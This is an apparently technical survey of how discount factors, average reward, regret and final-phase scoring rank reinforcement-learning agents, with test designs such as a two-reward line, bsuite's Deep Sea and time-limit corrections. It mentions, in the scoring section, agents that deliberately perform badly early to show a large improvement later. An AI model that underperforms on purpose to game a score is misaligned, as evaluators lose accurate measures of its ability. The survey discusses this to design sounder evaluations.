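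*Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 paper on near-Blackwell-optimal policies, describes a robot that can repeat either a printer loop, which earns an average of 1 per step, or a mail loop, which earns 2. A discounted agent chooses the printer loop if γ is below about 0.803. For instance, this threshold applies if the printer loop takes five steps and ends with a reward of 5, while the mail loop takes ten and ends with a reward of 20, because the mail loop then has the higher discounted value only when γ⁵ is above 1/3.

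The critical value can be arbitrarily close to 1, and nobody knows it in advance, because it depends on how long actions take to have an effect. Naik and colleagues add that most algorithms for learning discounted values become less stable as γ approaches 1. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) defines a "Blackwell discount factor", above which every policy that is optimal for the discounted problem is also Blackwell optimal. A designer who knows a value above this threshold can find a Blackwell-optimal policy with any ordinary discounted method that solves the problem exactly.

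If γ is too low, an agent may avoid its goal. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) gives an example with positions 0 to 5 in a row and a goal at 5. Staying at position 0 costs 1 per step, while the five steps to the goal cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. At γ = 0.9, staying forever has a discounted cost of 10 and walking to the goal has a discounted cost of 11.4, so the best discounted plan never reaches the goal. Walking has the lower discounted cost when γ is above about 0.916. For tasks with a goal, the paper's simplest remedy is to add an action that ends the task at the goal, which keeps the undiscounted total finite.

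Blackwell optimality also corrects part of what average reward leaves out. For γ near 1, the discounted return of a policy is approximately

gain/(1−γ) + bias

where the gain is the average reward, and the bias is the total reward earned above or below that average over the whole run. A has a gain of 0.9 and a bias of 0. B has a gain of 1.0 and a bias of −64, because it earned 0.8 too little on each of 80 steps. An agent that takes 8,000 steps to learn what B learns in 80 has the same gain and a bias of −6,400. Average reward ranks it level with B, while Blackwell optimality puts B first.

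The bias only breaks ties in average reward, so an agent that wastes a million steps and then earns 1.0 per step still ranks above one that earns 0.999 per step from the start. In environments with infinitely many states, there may be no Blackwell-optimal policy. The waiting game, for example, has none, because the best time to act keeps getting later as γ approaches 1.

### Regret

An evaluator can also score agents by their regret, measured against a reference policy, which is usually the best one for someone who knows the environment:

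R(m) = (reference policy's expected total over m steps) − (agent's expected total over m steps)

If the best policy earns 1.0 per step from the start, A's regret grows by 0.1 per step, reaching 10 after 100 steps and 100 after 1,000. B's regret reaches 64 at step 80 and stays there. The two regrets are equal at step 640, the same step at which the agents' total rewards are equal, because each agent's regret is the best policy's total minus its own.

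The shape of the regret curve is more informative than the ranking. Regret that keeps growing by a fixed amount per step shows that the agent has settled on an inferior policy. If regret levels off, the agent has learned what it needed to, and the final level is the total reward it lost while learning. For B this is 64, its bias with the sign reversed. Regret also makes environments easier to compare, because an agent doesn't get a low score merely for being in an environment with little reward.

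To calculate regret, an evaluator has to know how well the best policy does, which is often possible only in an environment built for the test. Even an agent that explores perfectly has some regret when compared with a policy chosen with full knowledge of the environment, so positive regret doesn't prove that the agent made a mistake. If an early error can do permanent damage, the reference policy has to start from step 1, or the score won't include that damage.

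### The data cost of average reward

The average-reward objective has no γ, but long delays still make learning hard. Theorists measure this difficulty by the span h of the best policy's bias, which is how much more total reward the agent can expect from the best starting state than from the worst. If a robot's worst starting position is ten steps from a fast charger that gives a reward of 1 per step, h is 10.

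In *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning*, Jiao, Woo and colleagues (2026) study how many samples an agent needs to find a policy whose average reward is within ε of the best. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. Jiao and colleagues compare their version with earlier results, including a lower bound by Wang and others (2022) and algorithms by Bravo and Contreras (2024) and Lee and others (2025). The table again leaves out constants and logarithms. S is the number of states and A is the number of actions.

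| Result | Samples | With S = 100, A = 4, h = 10, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound, Wang and others | SAh/ε² | 400,000 |
| Lee and others | SAh²/ε² | 4 million |
| Q-learning, Jiao and colleagues | SAh⁵/ε⁵ | 4 × 10¹² |
| Bravo and Contreras | SAh⁷/ε⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁶ |

Jiao and colleagues' algorithm takes SAh³/ε³ samples, or 400 million in this example, to estimate the best average reward without finding a policy. Lee and others need far fewer samples to find a policy, but their method is more complicated. When several agents learn together, the number of samples each one needs falls in proportion to the number of agents.

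Doubling the corridor to 20 steps doubles h, which multiplies the Q-learning bound for a policy by 32. These are upper bounds, and the algorithm may do better in practice. They also assume a simulator that can sample any action in any state on request, so they don't count the steps an agent takes to reach a state, which are much of the work of exploration.

Jiao and colleagues' algorithm still uses a discount factor, which it adjusts during learning. This is compatible with the position of Naik and colleagues, who object to discounting as the objective but accept that it may be appropriate inside an algorithm.

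### Average reward as a measure of exploration

Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, apply average reward to exploration itself. Their agent gets no reward from the environment. Its aim is to try every action in every state equally often in the long run, so they score it by the entropy of its visits:

H = −Σ d(s,a) log d(s,a)

where d(s,a) is the long-run share of steps on which the agent takes action a in state s. With four state–action pairs, equal shares give an entropy of 1.39. An agent that spends 97% of its time on one pair and 1% on each of the others scores 0.17. Entropy is equivalent to an average reward in which each visit earns −log d(s,a), so rare visits earn more.

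Adamczyk and colleagues argue that discounting is unsuitable here because it limits the agent's horizon to about 1/(1−γ) steps, and a good explorer should also reach states beyond that.

Adamczyk and colleagues' algorithm, EVE, calculates its policy from the environment's transition probabilities by repeatedly balancing the flow into each state–action pair against the flow out of it. Other methods usually have to run each new policy to estimate how often it visits each state. They tested EVE in grid worlds, including one where stepping off a cliff sends the agent back to the start. They compared it with methods including an earlier maximum-entropy algorithm, discounted learners with γ from 0.8 to 0.99, and an average-reward learner. Over five initialisations, EVE came close to the highest possible entropy, while the other methods reached lower entropy and needed more iterations.

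This is weak evidence against discounting, because EVE also did better than the learner that used average reward, so some of its advantage must come from how it computes the policy. The environments were small and deterministic, and EVE had a model of how they worked. The theory also requires that the agent can always return to every state, so it doesn't cover exploration that can do permanent damage.

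High entropy doesn't guarantee high reward, because an agent that keeps visiting every state equally never settles on the best one. Adamczyk and colleagues suggest using EVE to collect data before another agent learns a task, which separates exploration from the phase when reward counts.

### Scoring only the final phase

An evaluator can make the same separation by letting agents explore freely for F steps and scoring only the rest of an N-step run:

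score = (r_(F+1) + … + r_N)/(N−F)

With F = 80, A scores 0.9 and B scores 1.0. If the reward at each step varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.3, 72 scored steps per agent are enough for the difference of 0.1 to be twice its standard error. The whole test then takes 152 steps, far fewer than the 640 that B needs to catch up on total reward.

The choice of F still affects the result. An agent that needs 200 steps to explore gets little benefit from 80 free ones, and an agent that doesn't know about the free phase may not use it. The evaluator should report losses in the free phase separately, and may want to set a limit on them.

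Hernández-Orallo warns about opportunistic agents that start badly in order to show a large improvement later. This strategy helps if the score is the improvement from the first phase to the last, but not if it is the level of reward in the final phase. Measured by improvement, B scores 0.8 and A scores 0, and an agent that deliberately earned 0 at first and 0.9 later would beat both with a score of 0.9.

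### Delayed discounts

A sharp boundary at step F treats steps 80 and 81 completely differently. Jarboui and Akakzia (2022), in *Delayed Geometric Discounts*, use weights that rise gradually, reach a peak and then fall. The weights depend on a whole number D, the delay parameter, and on D+1 discount factors. If these factors all equal γ, the weight of a reward t steps ahead is

| D | Weight before normalising | Share after step 80 at γ = 0.99 | Score of A | Score of B |
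|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | γᵗ | 45% | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| 1 | (t+1)γᵗ | 81% | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 2 | (t+1)(t+2)γᵗ/2 | 95% | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 3 | (t+1)(t+2)(t+3)γᵗ/6 | 99% | 0.90 | 0.99 |

D = 0 is ordinary geometric discounting. At D = 2, B overtakes A without any change to γ.

The low weight on early steps applies to losses as well as gains. At D = 2 and γ = 0.99, the weight peaks around step 199, where a reward counts about 2,700 times as much as at step 1. Losing 1,000 units at the first step therefore lowers the score by less than losing one unit at step 199. The weights are also time-inconsistent if the agent restarts them at every step, because the best time to take a reward that is always available would stay about 200 steps away.

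Jarboui and Akakzia tested the method in mazes with a reward of 1, a deceptive reward of 0.9 and a penalty of −1 between them. Over 25 runs from all possible starting positions, policies trained with D around 3 earned a higher average undiscounted reward than policies trained with ordinary discounting. With D above about 6 or 7, training a policy that doesn't depend on time became unreliable, and the outcome depended on the policy's initialisation. A second algorithm, which lets the policy change with time for a limited number of steps before switching to ordinary discounting, worked even at D = 15.

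In a corridor of 2,000 positions with the two rewards at opposite ends, agents with a low γ reached the better reward from only about half of the starting positions, because they went to whichever end was closer. The best policy succeeded from every position once γ was high enough for the given D, much as in Blackwell optimality. Close to γ = 1, numerical errors made the results worse again. In five simulated robotics tasks, a version with a small delay began collecting positive rewards sooner than the standard algorithm it was based on.

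### Balanced environments and stopping while ahead

In Hernández-Orallo's balanced environments, a random agent can't raise its expected total just by acting more. Each reward is between −1 and 1, and random play earns zero on average, however fast the agent acts and whenever the test ends. For example, suppose there are two buttons, and the correct one gives 1 while the other gives −1. A random agent's expected total after 100 presses is 0, while a careful agent that makes 30 correct presses earns 30.

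When rewards include penalties, an agent that can stop whenever it likes can get a positive average reward without learning anything about the buttons. Suppose an agent presses at random until its total is above zero and then does nothing. Half the time it stops after one press, with an average of 1 per press. Otherwise it continues until it is one ahead. Its expected average across both cases is π/2 − 1, or about 0.57, if it is fast enough to finish. Hernández-Orallo gives 0.58 for stopping strategies of this kind.

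His remedy is an average with diminishing history. If an agent has taken n actions by the end of the test at time τ, the last of them at time t, the evaluator averages only the first n* rewards, where

n* = n × t/τ, rounded down

Nearly all of an agent's rewards count if it acts until the end. If another agent takes 100 actions in 10 seconds and then stops, only its first 50 rewards count after 20 seconds, and only the first 10 after 100 seconds. After 1,000 seconds only one counts, and soon after that none do, so the score is 0. Hernández-Orallo proves that a random agent acting at a constant rate has a score of zero in the limit, whether or not it stops.

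Agents can still gain by choosing when to act quickly and when to wait, although Hernández-Orallo proves that no single way of timing actions is best in every balanced environment. The rule also drops the latest rewards first, which is bad for agents that improve. If A and B both stop after 1,000 equally spaced steps and the test lasts twice as long, only their first 500 rewards count. A then scores 0.9 and B scores 0.872, although B was ahead when they stopped. An agent that stops because it has finished its job also loses its score. Hernández-Orallo says the timing problem doesn't arise for agents that act in discrete time, so an evaluator who requires every agent to take the same number of steps doesn't need this correction.

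### The two agents under each rule

For the balanced environment, the table assumes that random play earns 0.5 per step, and subtracts 0.5 from every reward.

| Rule | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric discounting, γ = 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.56 | A |
| Geometric discounting, γ = 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.94 | B |
| Quadratic discounting from step 1 | 0.90 | 0.21 | A |
| Delayed discounting, γ = 0.99, D = 1 | 0.90 | 0.84 | A |
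| Delayed discounting, γ = 0.99, D = 2 | 0.90 | 0.96 | B |
| Undiscounted reward per step, 100 steps | 0.90 | 0.36 | A |
| Undiscounted reward per step, 1,000 steps | 0.90 | 0.94 | B |
| Average reward | 0.90 | 1.00 | B |
| Blackwell comparison (gain, then bias) | 0.90, then 0 | 1.00, then −64 | B |
| Regret after 100 steps (lower is better) | 10 | 64 | A |
| Regret after 1,000 steps (lower is better) | 100 | 64 | B |
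| Final phase only, steps 81 to 1,000 | 0.90 | 1.00 | B |
| Balanced environment, total over 1,000 steps | 400 | 436 | B |
| Diminishing history, both active for all 1,000 steps | 0.90 | 0.94 | B |
| Diminishing history, both idle for the second half of the test | 0.90 | 0.87 | A |

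## Building test environments that reveal far-sighted behaviour

Agents A and B earn known rewards at every step, so comparing scoring rules on them takes only arithmetic. But an evaluator doesn't know in advance whether a real agent will give up reward now for more later. To find out, the evaluator needs environments in which short-sighted and far-sighted agents visibly behave differently.

### A line with two rewards

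The simplest such environment is a line of positions. The agent starts at one end, where staying put gives a reward of 1 per step. A site d steps away gives R per step, and the positions in between give nothing. If the agent knows all this, its normalised score is 1 for staying and γᵈR for leaving, so leaving is right only if γᵈR is greater than 1. The break-even discount factor is the d-th root of 1/R. (The robot's walk to the fast charger is the case R = 2 and d = 10.)

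| Far reward R | d = 5 | d = 20 | d = 100 | d = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.981 | 0.9952 | 0.99905 | 0.99981 |
| 2 | 0.871 | 0.966 | 0.993 | 0.9986 |
| 10 | 0.631 | 0.891 | 0.977 | 0.9954 |

To measure how far ahead an agent looks, the evaluator keeps R fixed and moves the far site back until the agent stops going there. If R is 2 and the agent goes to a site 20 steps away but not to one 100 steps away, it acts as if its γ were between 0.966 and 0.993. Repeatedly testing halfway between the longest distance the agent accepts and the shortest it refuses locates the cutoff to within one step in about seven more tests. With the same R, an agent with γ = 0.99 goes to the far site if it is up to 68 steps away.

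Varying R as well can show what kind of discounting the agent uses. Each site should give its reward only once, so that the agent chooses between 1 now and R after d steps. When R rises from 2 to 4, an agent with γ = 0.99 will wait up to 137 steps instead of 68, about twice as long. An agent that discounts hyperbolically with κ = 0.01 will wait up to about 300 steps instead of about 100, three times as long. A program that searches exactly 50 moves ahead will wait at most 50 steps for either value of R.

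An agent that always walks to the end of the line would pass all these tests, so some of the lines should have a far site that gives less reward than the near one. The run also has to be long enough for leaving to be the better choice. Over N unweighted steps, leaving earns R(N−d) and staying earns N, so leaving is better only if N is greater than Rd/(R−1). With R = 2 and d = 100, the run must be longer than 200 steps. In a 150-step run, leaving earns 100 and staying earns 150, so staying is the right choice.

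### When the agent has to find the far reward

Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Competitive exploration in structured environments*, use this line to model foraging animals. Their agent knows about the near reward but has to discover the far one. It explores using the common ε-greedy rule. With probability 1−ε it moves towards the best reward it has visited so far, or stays there, and with probability ε it moves to a random neighbouring position. Wolfe and Plotkin keep ε fixed throughout the agent's life and calculate which value gives the highest expected discounted reward.

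If the far site is ten steps away and gives a reward of 2.5, the best ε is zero. Some exploration is worthwhile if the reward is 5, or if it is 2.5 but the site is only five steps away. Beyond the shortest distances, the reward needed to make exploration worthwhile grows faster than the distance, and it falls only slowly as the effective horizon gets longer. Wolfe and Plotkin approximate it as 2d/ln(T/d²), where d is the distance in steps and T is the effective horizon 1/(1−γ). For d = 20 and a horizon of 100,000 steps, the reward has to be about 7, whereas an agent that already knew where the site was would go there for any reward above 1.0002.

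Most of this difference comes from how the agent searches. An ε-greedy agent usually turns back before it reaches the far site, and once it has found the site, it keeps wandering away. Making the horizon ten times longer only lowers the required reward from about 7 to about 5, so an evaluator who sees such an agent stay at the near site can't conclude that its γ is too low.

Wolfe and Plotkin also prove that if the far site is d steps away, with d at least 2, a low enough exploration rate ε always does worse than no exploration. The agent leaves the near reward with a frequency proportional to ε, but it needs at least d outward steps to reach the far site, and the chance of making them shrinks roughly as εᵈ. An engineer who gradually raises ε from zero will see the score fall at first, and may wrongly conclude that exploration never improves the score in this environment.

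Resets also shorten the effective horizon. In one extension of the model, the environment resets with probability κ at each step, and the agent returns to the near reward with no memory of the far one. The best exploration rate is then the same as in an environment without resets and with a discount factor of γ(1−κ), provided a known far reward is still worth walking to at that lower discount factor. If an evaluator uses γ = 0.999 and resets the environment every 250 steps on average, the effective horizon falls from 1,000 steps to 200.

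Most of the paper is about two agents that split any reward they collect at the same site. If one agent always stays at the near site, the reward needed to make exploring worthwhile for the other is half the usual amount, because staying is worth only half as much to it. A test of one agent's horizon should therefore exclude other agents.

### Deep Sea

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) introduced a collection of small diagnostic tests called bsuite. Each test fixes the environments, the number of episodes and the calculation that turns the results into a score from 0 to 1. Most tests come in a range of sizes or difficulties, so an evaluator can see where an agent starts to fail.

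Deep Sea tests exploration on a grid with N rows and N columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and moves down one row per step, going either left or right. Each move to the right gives a reward of −0.01/N, and each move to the left gives 0. If the agent goes right at all N steps, it also gets a reward of 1 at the end, for a total of 0.99. The action that moves the agent right differs from square to square but stays the same in every episode, so the agent can't succeed by repeating one action.

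Going right on every move is worth more than going left if γᴺ⁻¹, the weight of the final reward, exceeds the total discounted penalty for the moves, (0.01/N)(1−γᴺ)/(1−γ).

| Grid size N | Chance of success per episode with random moves | Going right is best if γ is above | Value of going right at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 1 in 1 million | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.88 | 0.60 |

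At γ = 0.99, the reward easily outweighs the penalties for going right, even on the largest grid, so if an agent with this discount factor fails, a short horizon isn't the reason. Deep Sea is difficult because the agent learns to go left to avoid these small penalties before it has ever found the reward. If it then picks a random action 5% of the time, it goes right with a probability of 2.5% per step. Even on the 10 × 10 grid, its chance of reaching the reward is only about 10⁻¹⁶ per episode.

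Osband and colleagues ran each agent for 10,000 episodes on grids from N = 10 to N = 50. The score is the percentage of runs in which the average regret drops below 0.9 in fewer than 2ᴺ episodes, the number that random moves would need on average. (The appendix gives a slightly different rule, which compares the agent's regret with 90% of a random agent's, so a report should state which rule it used.)

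The experiment compared three agents. DQN (deep Q-network) is Q-learning with a neural network, and it explores by taking 5% of its actions at random. Bootstrapped DQN trains several networks and guides its exploration by using the differences between them to measure uncertainty. A2C has a recurrent network, which gives it a memory. Only Bootstrapped DQN scored well on Deep Sea. The time it needed grew steadily with the grid size N, whereas the other two agents failed suddenly as N increased. Bootstrapped DQN couldn't solve the large grids with fewer than ten networks, but it solved them reliably with more.

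Later work has used bsuite to compare other methods of exploration. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) tested Bootstrapped DQN against two related algorithms, K-learning and soft Q-learning. All three used the same small network, so network size couldn't explain differences in their scores. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) tested agents that estimate their own uncertainty, all with γ = 0.99, and reported that the results broadly matched those of its bandit experiments.

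### Delayed rewards and memory

Another bsuite test, the discounting chain, directly targets the agent's horizon. Osband and colleagues describe it in one line and give its layout only in their code. The agent plays 1,000 episodes and is scored from 0 for random play to 1 for the best policy.

An evaluator could build a chain of this kind with three delays. The agent's first action commits it to a reward at step 1, step 10 or step 100. Two of the rewards are 1 and the third is 1.1. If the larger reward comes at step 10, waiting for it is best when 1.1γ⁹ is greater than 1, which requires γ above 0.9895. If it comes at step 100, γ must be above 0.99904. An agent with γ = 0.99 therefore waits for the larger reward at step 10 but not at step 100.

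When the bonus is at step 100, this agent takes the reward of 1 at step 1. A random agent gets the bonus in a third of its episodes and averages 1.03, so the short-sighted agent scores below random play. But if the bonus is at step 1, even the most short-sighted agent gets a perfect score. The evaluator therefore has to test each delay and report the results separately.

In bsuite, the discounting chain is one of several tests of credit assignment, or working out which earlier action led to a reward. DQN and Bootstrapped DQN did quite well on this group of tests, and A2C usually did worse. A good result for the group doesn't show that an agent has a long horizon, since the group also includes tasks such as catching a falling block.

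In Osband and colleagues' memory test, the agent sees one of two symbols at the first step. It then sees only a clock until step N, when it has to choose the action that matches the symbol. The length N ranges from 1 to 100. DQN and Bootstrapped DQN, which have no memory, learned nothing at lengths above 1. A2C did well up to a length of 30 and was no better than guessing beyond that. Osband and colleagues attribute this limit to its training algorithm, which traced errors back through only 30 steps.

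The discount factor can't change the best action in the memory test, because the only decision that matters comes right before the reward. A2C's failure at N = 50 is therefore not evidence of a short horizon. In the "umbrella" test, only the first decision matters, and a long chain of distracting variables comes after it. An agent that passes the memory test at length 50 but fails the umbrella test at that length can retain information for 50 steps but has trouble connecting an early action with a late result.

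### Finding the cause of a low score

Suppose an agent stays at the near site although the far one gives twice the reward. It may discount the far reward too heavily. It may also have never found that reward, have forgotten it, or be unable to work out how to reach it. The agent's behaviour and score are the same in all four cases.

The evaluator can separate these causes by changing one factor at a time, starting from the easiest possible version. In this version, the agent always sees a sign showing the size and position of the far reward, and a single action carries it there in five steps. If the agent takes that action, the evaluator makes the following changes in order, keeping each one when adding the next.

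| Change | Likely cause if the agent now fails |
|---|---|
| The ride takes 20 steps | Short horizon |
| There is no ride, and the agent has to cross a maze, 20 steps by the shortest route | Poor planning |
| The sign is visible only at the first step | Poor memory |
| There is no sign | Too little exploration |

With R = 2, an agent that takes the 5-step ride but not the 20-step one acts as if its γ were between 0.871 and 0.966. The evaluator can check this by raising R to 10. If the agent then takes the 20-step ride, it refused earlier because of discounting rather than a failure to learn the options.

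Planning and discounting are harder to separate, because an agent that plans badly takes longer to reach the far site. At γ = 0.98, that site is worth 1.34 if the agent crosses the maze in 20 steps but only 0.60 if it needs 60. An agent that plans badly may therefore be making the best choice for its abilities when it stays at the near site. To check this, the evaluator should remove the near reward, start the agent at the maze entrance, and count its steps to the far site.

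An agent can also have more than one fault, such as a short horizon and a poor memory. It then fails at the first change, and the evaluator learns nothing new from the later ones. The evaluator can make the first factor easy again, for instance by setting R large enough to outweigh the discount, and continue down the table.

An agent that learns from rewards alone can't read a sign, but the evaluator can start some training episodes at the far site so that the agent finds the reward without having to search. The agent may still need many visits to learn the way there. In Wolfe and Plotkin's model, the agent updates only the value of the position it is in, so knowledge of the far reward spreads back along the line one position at a time.

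*MDP Playground* (2019) provides ready-made software for this kind of test. It has a set of small, fast environments in which an evaluator can independently change the delay of rewards, their density, the amount of randomness and several other factors. The software also includes tools for adding many of these difficulties to existing environments, such as Atari games and simulated robots. For example, an evaluator can delay every reward in a familiar game by 20 steps and measure how much the agent's score falls.

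Osband and colleagues recommend small tests for diagnosing large systems. If an engineer improves an agent's exploration and its score on a difficult task doesn't change, either the new method doesn't work or exploration wasn't the problem. Finding out which on the full task could take days and cost thousands of dollars. Running all the bsuite tests on their DQN agent cost less than $6 in 2019. The tests might show that the engineer's agent can't assign credit over more than 20 steps.

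### Testing on random programs

Legg and Veness's 2011 test approximates the universal intelligence measure by sampling environments at random. They couldn't verify that an environment's total reward stayed under a cap, and they didn't want to discount later steps, so they used undiscounted trials of fixed length, with each reward between −100 and 100.

Each environment is a random program in BF, a programming language with eight symbols. Legg and Veness added a ninth that produces random output. At every step, the program reads the agent's actions and writes a reward and an observation. They discarded any program that ran for more than 1,000 computation steps between two actions, since it might never stop. They ran each remaining program twice, the second time with all rewards multiplied by −1, so a random agent has an expected score of zero.

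They tested six agents:

| Agent | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|
| Random | Picks any action with equal probability |
| Freq | Usually picks the action with the best average reward so far, ignoring its observations |
| Q(0) | Uses basic Q-learning |
| Q(λ) | Uses a more general form of Q-learning |
| HLQ(λ) | Works like Q(λ) but adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | Learns a model of the environment and searches ahead in it, as an approximation of AIXI |

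In trials of 100,000 steps, the scores rose in the order of the table, from Random to MC-AIXI. All the learning agents scored lower in shorter trials. Their order stayed the same except for MC-AIXI, whose complex model took longer to learn. Like agent B, it needs a long run to show its advantage. Legg and Veness tried to modify MC-AIXI to do equally well in short trials but did not succeed. Even 100,000 steps may not have been enough for the more complicated agents to reach their best level.

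Trials with discounting gave results consistent with those of shorter undiscounted trials, as one would expect from the effective horizon. This suggests that a discounted version of the test would have underrated MC-AIXI.

It is hard to tell from the test why an agent scores well. A high average could come from long-term planning or from quickly learning simple patterns. The environments are random programs that nobody designed to reward waiting or exploring, and Legg and Veness found many programs of about 30 symbols incomprehensible. The two-site line is better for measuring an agent's horizon, but random programs can be used to test whether its abilities carry over to environments that nobody chose with that agent in mind.

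They ran both agents on the same sample of programs, so neither could gain from drawing an easier set. This technique is useful for any comparison between two agents. The variance of the difference between two scores is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. If each score has a standard deviation of 10 and the correlation between them is 0.8, the variance of the difference is 100 + 100 − 160 = 40. With separate samples it would be 200, and the evaluator would need five times as many runs for the same precision.

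### How time limits distort a test

Every practical test has to stop, whether after a set number of steps, Atari frames or actions by a language-model agent. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of limit. Some tasks end at a fixed time. Others continue indefinitely, and engineers divide training into episodes only to give the agent more varied experience. Mishandling either kind of limit can make an agent look short-sighted or incompetent.

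If the task really ends, the best action can depend on the time left, so the agent needs to observe it. In one of Pardo and colleagues' examples, an agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump for a reward of 1. After jumping, it loses 1 at every remaining step. In a ten-step episode, jumping at once gives 1 − 9 = −8, and jumping at the last step gives 1. An agent that can't observe the time left can't tell the last step from the first, so the best it can do is never jump. An evaluator might mistake this for excessive caution or a failure to find the reward.

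They also tested PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, on 19 simulated control tasks with and without the remaining time as an input. Including the remaining time significantly improved PPO's performance and stability. The difference was larger at γ = 1 than at γ = 0.99, and without this input the undiscounted version often failed badly. An engineer who saw only the failed runs might blame the lack of discounting and reduce γ, although giving the agent the remaining time would have solved much of the problem.

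An agent that is told how much time remains may exploit the deadline. In one task, a one-legged hopping robot learned to throw itself forward in the last moments to gain distance, after which it would have fallen over. This is the right policy if only the final distance matters. If the robot is supposed to keep moving, the evaluator has to run the test past the training time limit to find out whether it can.

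When the task continues beyond the limit, the learning algorithm has to treat the cut-off differently from a true ending. Under the Bellman recursion, the target value of a position is r + γV, where r is the reward received there and V is the estimated value of the next position. The target is just r at a true ending, where there is no next position, but it should still be r + γV at a cut-off, because the agent would have kept collecting rewards. Pardo and colleagues call this correction partial-episode bootstrapping and describe leaving it out as a common mistake.

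Treating a time limit as a true ending can reverse the agent's choice on the two-site line. With R = 2, d = 20 and γ = 0.99, leaving is worth 1.64 times as much as staying, so the agent should leave. But if it is trained in 30-step episodes and the algorithm treats each cut-off as a true ending, leaving brings only ten steps of reward, with a discounted total of 15.6, while staying brings 26.0. The agent therefore learns to stay, as it would with any limit up to 45 steps. To an evaluator, its γ would appear to be below 0.966, although it is actually 0.99.

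Pardo and colleagues found the same effect in a small grid with two goals, one worth 50 and the other 20, where each move cost 1 and episodes ended after three steps. All their agents used γ = 0.99. The standard agent always headed for the closest goal, even when it didn't have enough time to reach it. An agent with a clock went to the closest goal if it could get there in time and otherwise stayed put. With partial-episode bootstrapping, the agent learned to go for the goal worth 50, even from starting positions more than three steps away.

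The correction also worked on the hopping robot. After training in episodes of only 200 steps, the agent kept hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours. Short training episodes therefore don't prevent an agent from learning behaviour that lasts, provided the algorithm doesn't treat the time limit as a real ending. An evaluator can check for this problem with another pair of environments that differ only in the training limit. If the agent trained with the longer limit goes to the far site and the one trained with the shorter limit stays, the cut-off is the likely cause.

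## Training, scoring and reporting when the discounts differ

Most published scores come from agents trained on one objective and scored on another. Atari agents, for example, often train with a discount factor γ of 0.99 but are scored without discounting. Their effective horizon is 100 steps, which is less than seven seconds of play at 60 frames per second and four frames per action. A standard episode can last 108,000 frames, or half an hour.

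Castro accepts that an undiscounted score lets researchers compare algorithms that use different values of γ, but argues that the mismatch between training and evaluation discounts gets too little attention. He asks papers to state both, including every training discount for agents that use several at once. The algorithms in a comparison may train with different discounts, but their scores have to use the same one. Otherwise identical behaviour can get different scores, as the robot's walk to the fast charger did.

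### When perfect learning still gives a lower score

Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the learning metric, which the agent optimises, from the performance metric, on which it is scored. They define the metric gap as

(score of the best possible policy) − (score of the policy that is optimal for the learning metric)

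with both scores on the performance metric. The gap is what an agent loses even if it learns perfectly.

They measured this gap in three small tasks, using the undiscounted score over 12 steps. In the first, the agent had to accept a small penalty to reach a large later reward, and high discount factors gave a smaller gap than low ones. In the second, low discount factors gave the smaller gap. In the third, wind pushed the agent towards a penalty, and an intermediate discount factor gave the smallest gap.

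The second result is the surprising one, and a simple example on a line reproduces it. A reward of 1 lies two steps to the agent's left, and a reward of 5 lies six steps to its right. If the agent goes left first, it collects both rewards in 10 steps and scores 6. If it goes right first, it would need 14 steps to collect both, which is past the deadline, so it scores only 5. The discounted objective has no deadline, and at γ = 0.99 it values going right first at 5.63 and going left first at 5.56. An agent goes left first only if its γ is below about 0.72, so the short-sighted agent scores higher here.

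But an agent that trained on the 12-step total and could observe the time left, as in Pardo and colleagues' experiments, would also go left first, so the high γ isn't really the cause.

### Why a shorter horizon can reduce error

A lower training discount can also help when the far-sighted policy is best, because agents have to learn from limited data. In the best-known work on this, Jiang and colleagues (2015) studied agents that estimate a model of their environment from samples and then calculate the best policy for that model. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) reviews this work and uses the term "planner overfitting" for policies that take advantage of errors in the model. Long plans are more exposed to such errors. If each predicted step has a 2% chance of being wrong, a 5-step prediction is entirely right 90%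 of the time and a 50-step prediction 36% of the time.

Jiang and colleagues proved an upper limit on the resulting loss. It is easiest to read in terms of effective horizons. Let H be the horizon the agent plans with and Hₑ the longer horizon of the evaluation discount. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss in discounted return is at most

(Hₑ − H) + 2cH²

The first term is the loss from neglecting later rewards, and the second is the loss from errors in the model. c is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples of each action in each state. It also grows slightly with H, because more policies can look optimal over a longer horizon. Ignoring that growth, the limit is lowest at H = 1/(4c), or at Hₑ if that is shorter. Four times as much data therefore doubles the best planning horizon, up to Hₑ.

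For an environment with ten states and two actions, an evaluation discount of 0.99 and 99% confidence, c is about 0.0075 with 100,000 samples of each action in each state. The best H is then 33 steps (γ = 0.97), which limits the loss to 83, compared with 150 when planning with the full 100 steps. With 400,000 samples, the best H rises to 67 steps.

These limits are far too high to use for choosing γ, since no policy in this environment can lose more than 100, but their pattern is more useful than the numbers. Arumugam and colleagues tested the pattern on random ten-state environments, giving the agents between 5 and 50 recorded runs of ten steps each. An intermediate planning discount gave the smallest loss, and the best discount rose as the agents got more data.

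*POMRL* (2022) extends this to agents that learn a series of related tasks. For these agents, the best planning discount rises with the number of samples per task and with the weight placed on accurate prior knowledge. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) derives a new limit on the loss and also considers agents that can't observe the whole state. It adds that a few states can make an environment require a γ close to 1, so a single discount factor may be too low in those states and needlessly high elsewhere.

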